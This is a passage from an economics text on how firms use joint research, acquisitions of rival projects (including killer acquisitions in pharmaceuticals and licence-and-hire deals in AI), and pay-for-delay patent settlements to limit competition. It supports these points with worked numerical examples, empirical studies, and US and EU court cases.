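The same threat can keep firms to an agreement to divide up markets. Baker and colleagues therefore worry that firms with valuable technology can collude more easily, even if their research contract contains nothing improper. Grossman and Shapiro (1986), in *Research joint ventures*, had worried about side agreements, such as promises to exchange price information.

In the cost-cutting example, if two firms that share results and coordinate budgets also agree on how much to sell, each would raise its research from 4 to 5 units because they keep more of the benefit, but they would cut total output from 12 to 10. Customers would still get more than the 8.57 units they would have had with no cooperation. If γ, which measures the cost of research, were above about 2.67, they would get less than with no cooperation.

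Two studies look for signs of such collusion among American ventures registered under a 1984 law that gives them milder antitrust treatment. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) tracks the market shares of firms in 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999. The researchers reasoned that firms using a venture to cut costs would gain market share, while those using it to raise prices would have to hold back output and so lose share to outsiders.

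Firms whose ventures included no competitors gained 3.4 percentage points of market share over three years. Those that met competitors showed no clear change on average, but results differed greatly among them. Many firms belonged to several ventures at once. Chevron, for example, met nine of its 31 competitors across its ventures but no more than five in any single one. The quarter of firms with the widest networks of competitors lost 2.8 points, and Duso and colleagues estimate that losses start when a network includes about 18 percent of a firm's direct competitors.

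Large ventures might also lose share because they are hard to manage. Duso and colleagues checked this by looking at firms with many partners outside their own industry, and found that these firms gained share. But the test relies on broad industry categories, which may not match the markets where firms compete, and the researchers inferred collusion without observing prices.

*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2022; begun as joint work by Goeree and Helland) tests whether firms use research joint ventures to collude. In 1993 the US Justice Department made it easier for the first member of a cartel to confess and escape prosecution. This made collusion riskier but left the research benefits of a joint venture unchanged. If firms had joined only for the research, the reform should not have changed how often they joined. Yet the probability of joining a venture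 fell by 41 percent among computer and chip makers, 34 percent in telecommunications and 33 percent in oil refining.

The estimated drop for computer and chip makers ranges from 21 to 90 percent, depending on how Sovinsky defines the market. Other changes in the 1990s could have discouraged joint ventures too, although Congress extended the legal protection to joint production in 1993, which should have encouraged them.

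Members of some known cartels also did research together. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines, while Micron avoided a fine by seeking amnesty. Sovinsky notes that these companies had taken part in research ventures, including SEMATECH. The overlap gives regulators a reason to look closely at such ventures, but it doesn't prove that the firms used them to arrange prices.

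## Buying the rival

Partners in joint research can hold back what they know, and they usually still compete to sell the result. A firm that buys its rival avoids both problems because it alone controls both projects. It may want to use the rival's technology or to keep it off the market, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

### What a rival project is worth to an incumbent

An incumbent, a firm that already sells in the market, has profits to protect, unlike the labs in the first section's race model, which had no products on sale. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 as a monopolist, and a start-up has just finished a competing product. If the start-up sells the product itself, each firm earns 50. If the incumbent owned both products, it would earn 120, because nobody could undercut its prices.

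The start-up will accept any price above 50. The incumbent earns 120 if it buys and 50 if it doesn't, so it can pay up to 70. The extra 20 is profit that competition between the two products would have eliminated. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Gilbert and Newbery showed that this extra profit can lead a monopolist to outspend a newcomer on research and patent the competing technology first, even if it never uses the patent. Economists call this incentive the efficiency effect, although it doesn't benefit customers.

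Gilbert and Newbery assumed that the firm willing to spend the most is certain to get the patent. Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, made the date of discovery uncertain and found that the newcomer may then do more research than the incumbent. The incumbent earns its present profits until somebody succeeds, so by finishing quickly it gives up profits that the newcomer does not have. This matters most when the invention is good enough to replace the old product completely. Whichever firm wins then has a monopoly, so the incumbent has no need to win in order to prevent competition between the two.

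In the first section's race, with a prize of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, each lab has a success rate of 0.696. If one lab has an old product that earns 0.05 a year until either lab succeeds, its success rate falls to 0.660, while its rival's falls only to 0.688, so the rival wins slightly more often.

A purchase nevertheless becomes more valuable. The two labs are worth 0.65 in total if they race and 0.82 under one owner, a gain of 0.17, compared with 0.12 when neither had a product. The owner also slows research more than in that earlier case, to 0.179 per lab instead of 0.270, because delay prolongs the profits from the old product. The expected wait rises from about nine months in a race to 2.8 years under one owner. Reinganum's objection therefore changes the prediction about who does more research, but doesn't remove the motive for buying a rival.

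Salant (1984), in a comment on Gilbert and Newbery's article, questioned their assumption that whoever wins the patent keeps it. In the example, a start-up that wins can sell to the incumbent for between 50 and 70. If they would agree on 60, winning is worth 60 to the start-up. It is also worth 60 to the incumbent, which would otherwise have to pay that price. Both have the same incentive to win, so the firm that can do the research more cheaply should do it, and the incumbent ends up with the technology either way. The prospect of a sale also raises the start-up's reward from 50 to 60, which encourages people to found companies that threaten an incumbent.

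### Buying a project to close it

Start-ups often sell before their product is finished, and the buyer must then decide whether to pay for the remaining work. Suppose the product in the example needs another 15 in spending and has a 50 percent chance of success. The start-up would continue, because it expects to gain 0.5 × 50 − 15 = 10. An incumbent that bought the project would stop, because success would raise its profit only from 100 to 120, giving an expected gain of 0.5 × 20 − 15 = −5.

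The incumbent would still buy the project. It expects to earn 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75 if it doesn't buy, but keeps 100 if it buys the project and closes it. It can therefore pay up to 25, and the start-up will sell for anything above 10.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, set out this logic and looked for it in the drug industry. In their model, a project's owner continues if the remaining cost is below

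ρΔ − L

Here ρ is the chance of success, Δ is the profit that success would add for that owner, and L is what the project's assets would sell for if the owner abandoned it. If L is zero, the limit in the example is 25 for the start-up and 10 for the incumbent. A killer acquisition, a purchase made to end the rival's project, can happen when the cost is between these limits. A buyer that is much better at development may still continue the project. If the incumbent's chance of success were 80 percent, its limit would rise to 16 and it would finish the product, but customers would still lose the price competition.

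In the model, a monopolist has the strongest reason to make such a purchase, because it would bear the whole loss of sales to a new product, whereas several sellers would share it. An incumbent whose patent is about to expire has less reason to buy, because it has little left to protect. If several incumbents face the same threat, each would prefer that another paid to remove it, but in the model a purchase by at least one of them still becomes more likely as their number grows.

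### Evidence from drug companies

Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 firms began between 1989 and 2010. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition through the same biological mechanism. They compared projects in overlapping purchases with projects in other purchases and with projects that nobody bought.

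In a typical year, about 20 percent of all drug projects showed some sign of development, such as a new trial or patent application. Before a purchase, projects that overlapped with the buyer's own progressed at a similar rate to those that didn't. Afterwards, the overlapping projects were 23.4 percent less likely than the others to show signs of development. The gap was larger, about 36 percent, where few competing drugs were on sale, and there was no clear gap where there were many. It was also larger when the buyer's own patent still had years to run.

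Some innocent explanations fit these findings poorly. The effect was at least as large when the target had only one drug, which suggests that buyers were not just keeping the best of several projects and dropping the rest. Only 22 percent of the target's inventors eventually worked for the buyer, and they did not become more productive there, so buyers probably did not want the scientists more than the drug. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the price at which companies had to notify the US antitrust agencies, while other purchases did not.

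Cunningham and colleagues estimate from these differences that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the purchases in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. They give the example of Questcor, which sold the only drug of its kind for infantile spasms. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor, which it did not develop. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, brought a complaint, and Questcor's parent company, Mallinckrodt, paid $100 million to settle it in 2017.

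The estimate is a statistical inference about motive, and it depends on counting projects with no further reported activity as closed. Companies had reported ending only 14 percent of the projects. Many drugs also fail for ordinary reasons. Even when the buyer had no competing drug, about 71 percent of purchased projects showed no further activity, and overlap with the buyer's own drugs raised that share by 15 percentage points. Economists Incorporated's *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a consultancy's critique, adds that nobody knows how many of the closed projects would have reached the market.

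In *Ex-post evaluation*, a study for the European Commission, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) examined individual deals to get closer to motive. They found 6,315 drug-industry deals between 2014 and 2018, including licences and research agreements, and could establish the scope of 3,193. Of these, 240 brought together projects that might have competed. In 89 of the 240, one of the projects then stopped without a clear technical or safety reason. These suspicious cases make up about 3 percent of the 3,193. They conclude that public information can rarely confirm or rule out a killer acquisition, and that investigators would need the companies' internal documents.

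*Killing Innovation*, a law article, argues that stricter review would raise costs for all overlapping purchases while probably stopping few killer acquisitions, because so many of these purchases have harmless or beneficial motives. Even Cunningham and colleagues consider the overall effect on society uncertain, since the chance of selling to an incumbent may encourage people to start projects. The usual defence of such purchases, that a large buyer finishes the work sooner, has mixed support. Buccirossi and colleagues cite an earlier study for the Commission that found that development did not speed up after purchases, and another that found small firms' drugs more likely to succeed when an experienced larger firm was their partner.

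A buyer can also close its own project and keep the one it bought. Buccirossi and colleagues cite work by the economists Crawford, Valletti and Caffarra on such "reverse" killer acquisitions, in which an incumbent buys a product it would otherwise have tried to develop. A count of abandoned start-up projects does not include this loss, because the abandoned project is the buyer's.

### Genzyme, Novazyme and Maze

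The FTC has treated purchases of this kind very differently, as in two deals over Pompe disease, a rare inherited condition that weakens the muscles. In September 2001, when no treatment existed, Genzyme, an American biotechnology company, bought Novazyme, a much smaller one. Both had been trying to make a replacement for the enzyme that patients lack.

The reward for coming first was large because US law gives the first company to win approval for a rare-disease drug seven years of protection against a competing version of the same drug. The FTC investigated after the purchase and closed its inquiry in January 2004. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, argued that neither theory nor evidence shows that fewer research competitors generally means less innovation. He warned that presuming harm in such cases would "routinely block[] mergers likely to accelerate innovation". Commissioner Mozelle Thompson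 dissented, seeing "no compelling reason" to treat a merger of research projects more leniently than a merger of sellers.

After the purchase, Genzyme compared the candidate enzymes it had access to and chose one from its own laboratory. US regulators approved that enzyme in 2006. Muris's supporters can argue that common ownership let the company pick the best candidate early. But the purchase also ended a parallel attempt that might have succeeded sooner, and nobody can observe when two separate companies would have finished.

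The French drug company Sanofi acquired Genzyme in 2011, and with it an infused treatment for Pompe disease. In May 2023 Sanofi agreed to take an exclusive licence to a pill for the disease from Maze Therapeutics, a small company that had completed early safety trials. Sanofi would pay $150 million at the start and up to $600 million more if the drug did well. In Gallini's model the incumbent grants a licence to the challenger, whereas Sanofi was an incumbent taking one from a challenger. An exclusive licence would have let Sanofi decide whether the pill went forward, as a purchase would have.

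The FTC sued in December 2023, alleging that Sanofi was protecting a monopoly, and Sanofi dropped the deal without a trial. Five months later Maze licensed the pill to Shionogi, a Japanese company with no Pompe treatment of its own, for the same $150 million upfront. Sanofi's upfront offer therefore included no obvious premium for removing a competitor, though this does not show what Sanofi would have done with the pill.

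### Edwards and JenaValve

No court ruled on either Pompe deal, but in January 2026 a court ruled on a purchase that would have ended a research race. The court had unusually good evidence, from the companies' own documents, of how the rivals had affected each other. The case concerned aortic regurgitation, in which a heart valve leaks. More than 100,000 Americans have a severe form, and the only approved US treatment was open-heart surgery, which is too dangerous for many of them. Two start-ups were testing replacement valves that doctors can insert through an artery.

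The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Edwards Lifesciences Corp* (2026) describes a race between JenaValve and JC Medical, in which JenaValve was ahead. JenaValve finished enrolling 180 patients in its main trial in August 2022 and began applying for approval in March 2023. JC Medical started a preliminary trial with 15 patients in October 2023 and received permission in May 2024 for its main trial. JC Medical's valve came in larger sizes, so it could treat about 30 percent more patients.

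Edwards Lifesciences, a large maker of heart valves, had tried to develop its own device and given up. On July 22, 2024, it agreed to buy JC Medical for $115 million, and the next day it agreed to buy JenaValve for up to $945 million. It told neither company about the other deal. A JenaValve employee said Edwards had "just bought the AR [aortic regurgitation] market".

The price for JC Medical was just below the $119.5 million at which Edwards would have had to notify the antitrust agencies. Edwards also invested $25 million in the seller's parent company, which helped close the gap between its offer and what the seller wanted. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar clustering of deals below the notification threshold. In this case, an email in evidence referred to the notification rule as a concern in the negotiations.

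The rivals had clearly sped each other up. JenaValve's management told its board in March 2024 that it was "imperative" to accelerate a larger valve, because JC Medical already had one. Another presentation that month cited competition from JC Medical four times as a reason to start a further trial in healthier patients sooner. JC Medical wrote that it needed to begin its main trial before JenaValve won approval. The pressure continued after Edwards took over JC Medical. When the FTC sued in August 2025 to stop the JenaValve purchase, Edwards' chief executive told the JC Medical team to go faster.

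Some evidence was less favourable to the FTC. A doctor who had led work on JenaValve's trial testified that two trials at the same hospital can slow each other down because they divide the eligible patients. The District Court accepted that suitable hospitals were not scarce, but found that competition for the preferred ones had still led JenaValve to enrol patients faster. JC Medical's parent had also planned to close its American operation by the end of May 2024 unless it found a buyer or other funding, so the race might have ended even without Edwards, although another buyer could have kept it going.

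The FTC wanted the court to presume harm from market shares, as courts often do when two large sellers merge. Neither company sold its valve commercially in the United States, so the FTC's economist calculated shares from the number of hospitals in each company's trials and the number of valves implanted. On either measure, the merged firm would have had 100 percent. The court was not convinced that the presumption holds for research. It quoted Muris's warning from the Genzyme case, noted that the FTC's views had changed, and left the question undecided because the other evidence was strong enough without the presumption.

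Edwards argued that it would have good reason to improve its valve even without a rival, and its economist calculated that developing JC Medical's larger sizes would add $76 million to its profit. The court replied that this addressed the wrong question, because an owner of both valves would naturally develop the one that could treat more patients. The economist had not asked whether developing larger sizes of both would be profitable. Internal notes suggested that Edwards might not do both. It planned to launch JenaValve's valve first and follow it with JC Medical's as the second generation, and it had not decided whether to continue JenaValve's work on larger sizes.

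The court granted a preliminary injunction on January 9, 2026, and Edwards abandoned the purchase. According to Weil, a law firm, this was the first time the FTC had persuaded a court to block a merger between research projects that were years from approval. The FTC had to show only a reasonable probability that the merger broke the law against purchases that may substantially reduce competition.

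Edwards had also argued that JenaValve needed its money and expertise. The court put little weight on this because JenaValve was close to approval and had other ways to raise money (A&O Shearman, *Federal District Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Blocking Pre-Commercial Heart Valve Acquisition*, 2026). The court was right that JenaValve could manage alone. JenaValve won approval on its own, MedTech Dive reports, and launched the valve on April 1, 2026, according to Cardiac Interventions Today.

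The longer-term benefit of keeping the companies apart is harder to judge. Edwards paused its own trial twice in 2025 and expected approval no earlier than 2029, so JenaValve may have the market to itself for about three years. JenaValve had planned to raise its list price at launch for that reason. During that time, patients may gain more from JenaValve's efforts to stay ahead than from lower prices.

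### Licence-and-hire deals in AI

The largest AI developers have not bought one another, although OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023. Large technology companies have instead used licence-and-hire deals, in which they license a start-up's technology and hire its leading staff but leave the company in existence. The payment lets the start-up compensate its investors, much as a purchase would. In the five best-known deals the licence was non-exclusive, so the start-up could in principle license others too.

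| Start-up and buyer | Reported payment | What the buyer licensed | Who moved | What the start-up did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft (March 2024) | $650 million | Language models | Two co-founders, including Mustafa Suleyman, and most of about 70 staff | Turned to AI software for businesses |
| Adept, Amazon (June 2024) | About $330 million | Technology for AI agents, models and some data | Chief executive David Luan, other co-founders and much of the team | Kept a smaller business in workplace agents |
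| Character.AI, Google (August 2024) | About $2.7 billion | Language-model technology | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas and about 30 researchers | Kept its chatbot service, relying more on others' models |
| Windsurf, Google (July 2025) | $2.4 billion | Coding technology | Chief executive Varun Mohan, a co-founder and about 40 staff | Sold its remaining business to Cognition |
| Groq, Nvidia (December 2025) | About $20 billion | Designs for chips that run AI models | Founder Jonathan Ross, its president and other staff | Kept its cloud service under a new chief executive |

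The first three start-ups had been building large models and largely stopped after their deals. Windsurf made a coding tool that relied mainly on other companies' models, and Groq made chips, so neither deal removed a developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). Windsurf's product also kept competing under its new owner. In January 2026 Google DeepMind made a smaller deal of the same type with Hume AI, a developer of voice models, hiring its chief executive and about seven engineers.

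These deals differ from a killer acquisition because the buyer keeps the researchers working. A drug company that closes a project saves the cost of further trials, whereas Microsoft and Google hired people to do more research. The race therefore lost a competitor but probably little of its total effort. Microsoft set up a new AI division under Suleyman, and Google put Shazeer to work on its Gemini models.

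Preventing competition also seems an unlikely main motive for the first three deals. In the first section's example with three labs, two of them gained very little from a deal because the third benefited without joining. These start-ups faced more than three stronger competitors, and Adept said that if it had kept training its own general models, it would have had to devote much of its attention to raising money. Microsoft paid far less for Inflection than the $4 billion investors had valued it at a year earlier. Nvidia's reported payment to Groq, by contrast, was nearly three times Groq's latest valuation of $6.9 billion. Groq's chips were an alternative to Nvidia's for running models, so Nvidia may have paid the premium to remove a competitive threat, but it could equally have paid it for the designs and the team.

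A company may also hire a team partly so that a competitor cannot. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models two competitors that can each take over a start-up from an unrelated market for its staff. Because the staff would strengthen whichever firm hired them, one firm may take them even when they would be more productive at the start-up, a result the paper calls talent hoarding. The Windsurf deal at least fits the setting, since OpenAI had agreed to buy the whole company for about $3 billion and Google announced its own deal as soon as OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired.

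US rules on notifying regulators before a deal apply mainly to purchases of shares and assets, so a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers can fall outside them. The FTC opened an inquiry into Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection in 2024 and asked Amazon for information about its deal with Adept. The Justice Department later examined whether Google had structured its Character.AI deal to avoid review. In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to escape merger review.

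European authorities looked further into the Inflection deal. In September 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that the team and its know-how amounted to a business, so Microsoft's deal counted as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but dropped the matter after the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission could not take cases from national authorities that lacked the power to review them. In November Germany's authority also considered the deal a merger, but found that it had no jurisdiction because Inflection had done too little business in Germany.

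## Paying a drug rival to stay out of the market

A company can also keep a rival out of the market by paying it to wait, rather than buying it. US courts normally treat such a deal as plainly illegal. Drug companies have argued that a patent changes this, because its owner already has a right to exclude rivals. In a reverse payment, the owner of a drug patent pays a challenger that agrees to stay out of the market for a time. The payment is called "reverse" because a company accused of infringing a patent usually pays the patent's owner.

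The challenger has usually finished most of its development work, so the deal saves little research. The parties gain mainly by not competing, as an incumbent does when it buys a start-up whose product is ready to sell.

### Why the patent owner pays

The Hatch-Waxman Act, a US law of 1984, lets a company sell a generic drug, a copy of an approved brand-name drug, without repeating the brand's expensive trials. For each patent the brand has listed, the generic maker must either wait for it to expire or certify that it is invalid or that the copy does not infringe it. The Act counts that certification as infringement, so the two sides can litigate the patent before the generic is sold. If the brand sues within 45 days, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must usually withhold approval for about 30 months, unless a court decides sooner.

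A ruling that the patent is invalid opens the market to every generic maker, not only the challenger. To make going first worthwhile, the Act gives the first challenger 180 days of sales before any other generic maker can compete. This head start can be worth several hundred million dollars, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013), the leading decision on reverse payments. If the first challenger forfeits the head start, no later challenger can have it.

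These rules reverse the usual bargaining position. A company that has been selling an infringing product may owe damages, so it pays the patent holder to settle. A generic maker that has sold nothing owes no damages and pays only its legal costs if it loses in court, whereas the brand risks losing its existing monopoly.

### A worked example

Suppose a patent has ten years left. The brand earns 100 a year alone, but after a generic enters, the brand earns 40 and the generic maker 20. The generic maker has a 40 percent chance of winning its challenge to the patent in court. For simplicity, the court decides at once and nobody has legal costs.

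If they litigate, the brand expects 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 400 = 760, and the generic maker expects 0.4 × 200 = 80. If the generic maker stays out until the patent expires, they have 1,000 to share. The generic maker will accept anything above 80, and the brand will pay up to 240. The table shows a payment of 160, which splits the gain equally.

| | Brand | Generic maker | Total | Expected years of competition |
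|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | 760 | 80 | 840 | 4 |
| No entry for ten years, payment of 160 | 840 | 160 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Entry after six years, no payment | 760 | 80 | 840 | 4 |

Together, the companies gain 160 from the payment, and customers lose an expected four years of lower prices. The brand would pay up to 240, which is more than the 200 that the generic maker would earn if it won the case and sold its drug for ten years. The Supreme Court cited indications that brands have sometimes paid challengers more than the challengers could have earned by winning.

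If the rival enters after six years and receives no payment, everyone gets the same expected result as from litigation. Customers are certain to get four years of competition, instead of having a 40 percent chance of ten years.

A payment is worth most when the patent is weak. If the challenger had a 90 percent chance of winning, any payment between 180 and 540 would leave both sides better off. The weak patent would then protect the monopoly for as long as a strong one, and customers would lose an expected nine years of competition.

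The generic maker could start selling before the court rules and earn 20 a year. But if it then lost the case, it would owe the brand 60 a year in lost profit. With a 60 percent chance of losing, it would expect to owe 36 a year, which is more than it would earn.

### What a large payment reveals

Shapiro (2003) proposed a test for patent settlements: customers must be at least as well off as they would have been if the lawsuit had continued. An earlier version, *Antitrust Limits to Patent Settlements* (2001), applies the test to entry dates. If a patent has L years left, the lawsuit would take T years, and the patent owner would win with probability θ, customers gain from an agreed entry date only if it comes before

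T + θ(L − T)

In the example, this gives six years. If the lawsuit took two years and the generic maker stayed out of the market during that time, it would give 6.8 years, because competition through litigation would then start later.

A court can sometimes apply the test without judging the patent's strength or validity, because it can infer delay from the payment. Each year of delay is worth 60 to the brand. If the brand pays 30 more than it saves in legal costs, it must expect the deal to delay entry by at least six months compared with litigation. This is true whether its chance of winning in court is 10 percent or 90 percent.

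Inferring the delay from the payment assumes that the brand cares only about its average profit. A cautious company might pay more to avoid even a small risk of losing its monopoly. Suppose the challenger has only a 5 percent chance of winning, which costs the brand an expected 30, but the brand pays 100 to remove that risk. The payment would suggest a delay of at least 1.7 years, although customers have lost an expected half a year of competition. The settlement still fails Shapiro's test, but the harm is smaller than the payment suggests.

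A payment can also help the two sides settle when they disagree about the odds. Suppose the brand puts the challenger's chance of winning at 30 percent and the challenger puts it at 50 percent. Without a payment, the brand will not accept entry before year seven, and the challenger will not wait beyond year five. A payment of 60 with entry after eight years gives each what it expects from litigation, and larger payments with later entry leave both better off. These settlements postpone competition. If the true chance is 40 percent, entry after eight years gives customers two fewer years of competition than they could expect from litigation.

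A payment may also buy services from the generic maker, such as marketing or manufacturing. If those services are worth the price, the brand-name maker has paid nothing for delay. Shapiro would therefore compare the value of everything each company gives the other.

### The Actavis decision

The Supreme Court case concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel sold by Solvay Pharmaceuticals. Actavis challenged Solvay's patent first, followed by Paddock Laboratories. A third company, Par, shared Paddock's costs. All three settled with Solvay in 2006. Actavis agreed to stay out of the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and the others made similar promises. Solvay agreed to pay Paddock $12 million, Par $60 million, and Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years.

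The companies said that Solvay was paying for services, including Actavis's promotion of AndroGel to urologists. The FTC alleged that the services were worth little and that Solvay was paying its rivals to delay their generics. A lower court dismissed the case because Solvay's patent, if valid, would have kept the generics off the market even longer.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to three. Solvay's rights depended on whether the patent was valid and whether the generics infringed it, and the settlement had ended the lawsuit in which a court could have decided both questions. The majority reasoned, much as Shapiro had, that a large unexplained payment can serve as a "workable surrogate for a patent's weakness". It required courts to apply the rule of reason, weighing each agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, and rejected the FTC's proposal to presume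 such payments illegal. It accepted that a company could justify a payment as saved legal costs or a fair price for services.

In dissent, Chief Justice Roberts argued that a company acting within the limits of a valid patent cannot harm competition unlawfully. He added that a patent owner who was 95 percent sure of winning might still pay heavily to avoid the risk of losing. The majority replied that even then the owner is probably paying to prevent a risk of competition, and that preventing it is the relevant harm. This seems right if the courts are to protect customers' chance of lower prices, although a company can then be liable for a payment that protected a valid patent.

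Roberts also predicted that the decision would discourage settlements, and even challenges to patents, because generic makers would have less to gain from suing.

### Payment without cash

After *Actavis*, companies could no longer rely on a patent to protect a cash deal, and attention turned to other ways of passing value to a challenger. The most common is a promise by the brand-name company not to sell an authorised generic, an unbranded version of its drug sold directly or through a partner. The first challenger's 180 days of exclusivity do not keep this version off the market. With the promise, the challenger faces no generic competitor during its most profitable months.

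Schildkraut (2018), in *Actavis, Authorized Generics, and the Future of Antitrust Law*, criticised lower courts for extending the Supreme Court's reasoning to these promises. The argument for extending it is that the brand gives up sales and the challenger receives them. The FTC later condemned a settlement with the generic maker Impax that combined such a promise with a large payment, and a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's decision.

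A limit on how much the generic maker may sell can have the same effect. In the worked example, suppose the brand licenses the challenger at once but allows it only a tenth of the market. Because the challenger can't sell more than that, it has no reason to cut its price. It earns about 10 a year, or 100 over ten years, which is more than the 80 it expects from litigation. The brand keeps about 900, which is more than the 760 it expects from litigation. No cash changes hands, and customers can buy a generic from the first day, but the price hardly falls.

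The FTC found 23 settlements with quantity limits, covering eight drugs, among those filed in fiscal years 2018 to 2021. It notes that a generous limit may allow almost normal competition, so each agreement needs its own investigation.

A lawsuit over Revlimid, a cancer drug, tests a similar theory. Hospitals, insurers and others allege that Celgene, which owned the patents, settled with generic makers on terms that let them share the market and charge unusually high prices. On September 29, 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey accepted that those higher prices could count as payment and refused to dismiss the parts of the case he considered (*In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation*). He had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so the plaintiffs still have to prove them.

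### Stricter rules in Europe and California

EU law is stricter on these settlements. Authorities need not prove that an agreement raised prices if it restricts competition "by object", meaning that it is harmful by its nature. In *Generics (UK)*, a 2020 case about the antidepressant paroxetine, the EU's Court of Justice held that a patent settlement falls into this category if the only explanation for the transfer of value is the companies' shared interest in not competing. In 2021 the court upheld fines against Lundbeck and several generic makers over citalopram, another antidepressant.

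The court later applied this approach to Servier, maker of the blood-pressure drug perindopril. The European Commission had fined Servier more than €330 million and the generic makers about €97 million, according to a 2024 case summary by the law firm Walder Wyss. In June 2024 the court largely upheld the Commission's decision, as Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues (2024) report in *EU Court of Justice Takes a Firm Stance Against Patent Settlement Agreements*. It reinstated the finding against Servier's agreement with the generic maker Krka, which a lower court had annulled. Krka had agreed to stay out of some national markets, and its "payment" was a licence for others.

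The newest European judgment concerns a 2005 agreement between Teva and Cephalon. Teva promised not to sell its own version of Cephalon's sleep-disorder drug modafinil or challenge Cephalon's patents, and the two companies also arranged a package of commercial transactions (Sidley's *EU General Court Issues Judgment in Teva Cephalon Patent Settlement Case* (2023)). On October 23, 2025, the Court of Justice agreed that only the companies' commercial interest in not competing explained the transactions, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2025). The companies must pay fines totalling €60.5 million.

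Under a 2019 California statute, courts presume that a settlement is anticompetitive if the challenger receives anything of value and agrees to limit or postpone its research, production or sales. A promise by the brand-name company not to sell an authorised generic counts as value. The companies can try to rebut the presumption, and the statute exempts some payments, such as limited legal costs. A federal court has barred the state from enforcing the statute against settlements made outside California, which greatly reduces its reach.

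### How settlements changed after Actavis

Drug companies must file their patent settlements with US regulators, so the FTC has an unusually complete record. The newest figures, published in January 2025 in the FTC's *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2021*, run to September 2021. The last row of the table counts settlements that both delayed the generic and paid its maker, except those where the only payment was for legal fees of less than about $7 million.

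| Fiscal year | 2010 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All final settlements | 113 | 140 | 145 | 160 | 232 | 245 | 199 |
| Delay with a larger or different payment | 17 | 33 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Openly paid delay has almost disappeared. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2013, when most of that fiscal year had passed, so part of the fall to 15 must have come before the ruling, perhaps because companies were waiting for it. But the later drop to almost nothing is hard to explain without the ruling.

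The evidence so far goes against Roberts's prediction about settlements. Companies settled more cases after the ruling than before it. In 2021 they reached 152 settlements that delayed the generic without any apparent payment, the kind of deal the majority had recommended.

The figures are weaker evidence on whether customers get generics sooner. The FTC counted 17 settlements in 2021 with terms that might amount to payment, including 11 with quantity limits. Twelve of the 17 also covered legal fees. The FTC did not judge whether any of them was unlawful. A before-and-after count also cannot show whether the agreed entry dates match those litigation would have produced.

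Courts are still hearing cases over older deals. In 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania sent claims over the cholesterol drug Niaspan towards trial after finding enough evidence of a dispute (Law360's *Teva, AbbVie To Face Trial Over Niaspan Pay-For-Delay Claims*). An appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case over Lipitor, another cholesterol drug, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the claim (Law360's *3rd Circ. Upholds Dismissal Of Lipitor Pay-To-Delay Case*). That ruling did not depend on whether the settlement was lawful.

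### Whether one payment attracts more challengers

A brand that pays one challenger gives others a reason to sue. In the worked example, each new challenger with a 40 percent chance of winning would want at least 80. After three such payments the brand would have 760 left, no more than it expected from fighting the first lawsuit. This may be why such payments are rare in other industries. The Supreme Court cited legal scholars who found that, outside pharmaceuticals, it is "virtually unheard of" for a sole patent owner to pay an accused infringer to settle.

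US drug law makes later challengers less of a threat. They cannot get the 180 days of exclusivity, and if they prove the patent invalid, they open the market to everyone else. Suppose a later challenger would earn 50 from winning, instead of 200. It expects 20 from a lawsuit and will not sue if its legal costs are higher than that. If its costs are lower, the brand can still buy it off cheaply. A later challenger may also have to wait out its own 30-month delay.

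Companies often strengthen this protection in the settlement. In 2021, 167 settlements let the generic maker enter before the patent expired, and 166 of them had clauses that could make the entry date earlier, commonly if another company started selling a generic or defeated the patent in court. A later challenger that won in court would therefore soon also face competition from the generic makers that had settled. Actavis's agreement with Solvay had a similar clause.

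Roberts doubted that these limits were strong enough. All companies that file on the first possible day share the exclusivity, and in 2005 an average of 11 did so for each drug, so a brand-name company might have to pay all of them. He also argued that later challengers have about as much reason to sue as challengers in any other industry. But Solvay found it worthwhile to pay three companies, and the 33 paid settlements in 2012 suggest that many brand-name companies were not deterred.

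A patent owner may benefit from a law that stops it from paying a rival to stay out. Chiou and Schmidtke (2010) model a challenger that must spend money on entering before the patent dispute begins. If the law limits what the challenger can gain from a settlement, it may decide not to enter, and the patent owner can be better off than under a more lenient rule. Without such a law, a challenger that has already entered would have good reason to expect an offer, even if the owner had announced that it would never pay.

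Paying a rival to stay out is therefore most likely to work when others would take a long time to replace it, or would earn much less by doing so. If new rivals can appear quickly and expect the same reward, the company that paid the first may have to pay the next a similar amount.

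## Patent pools in sewing machines, aircraft and radio

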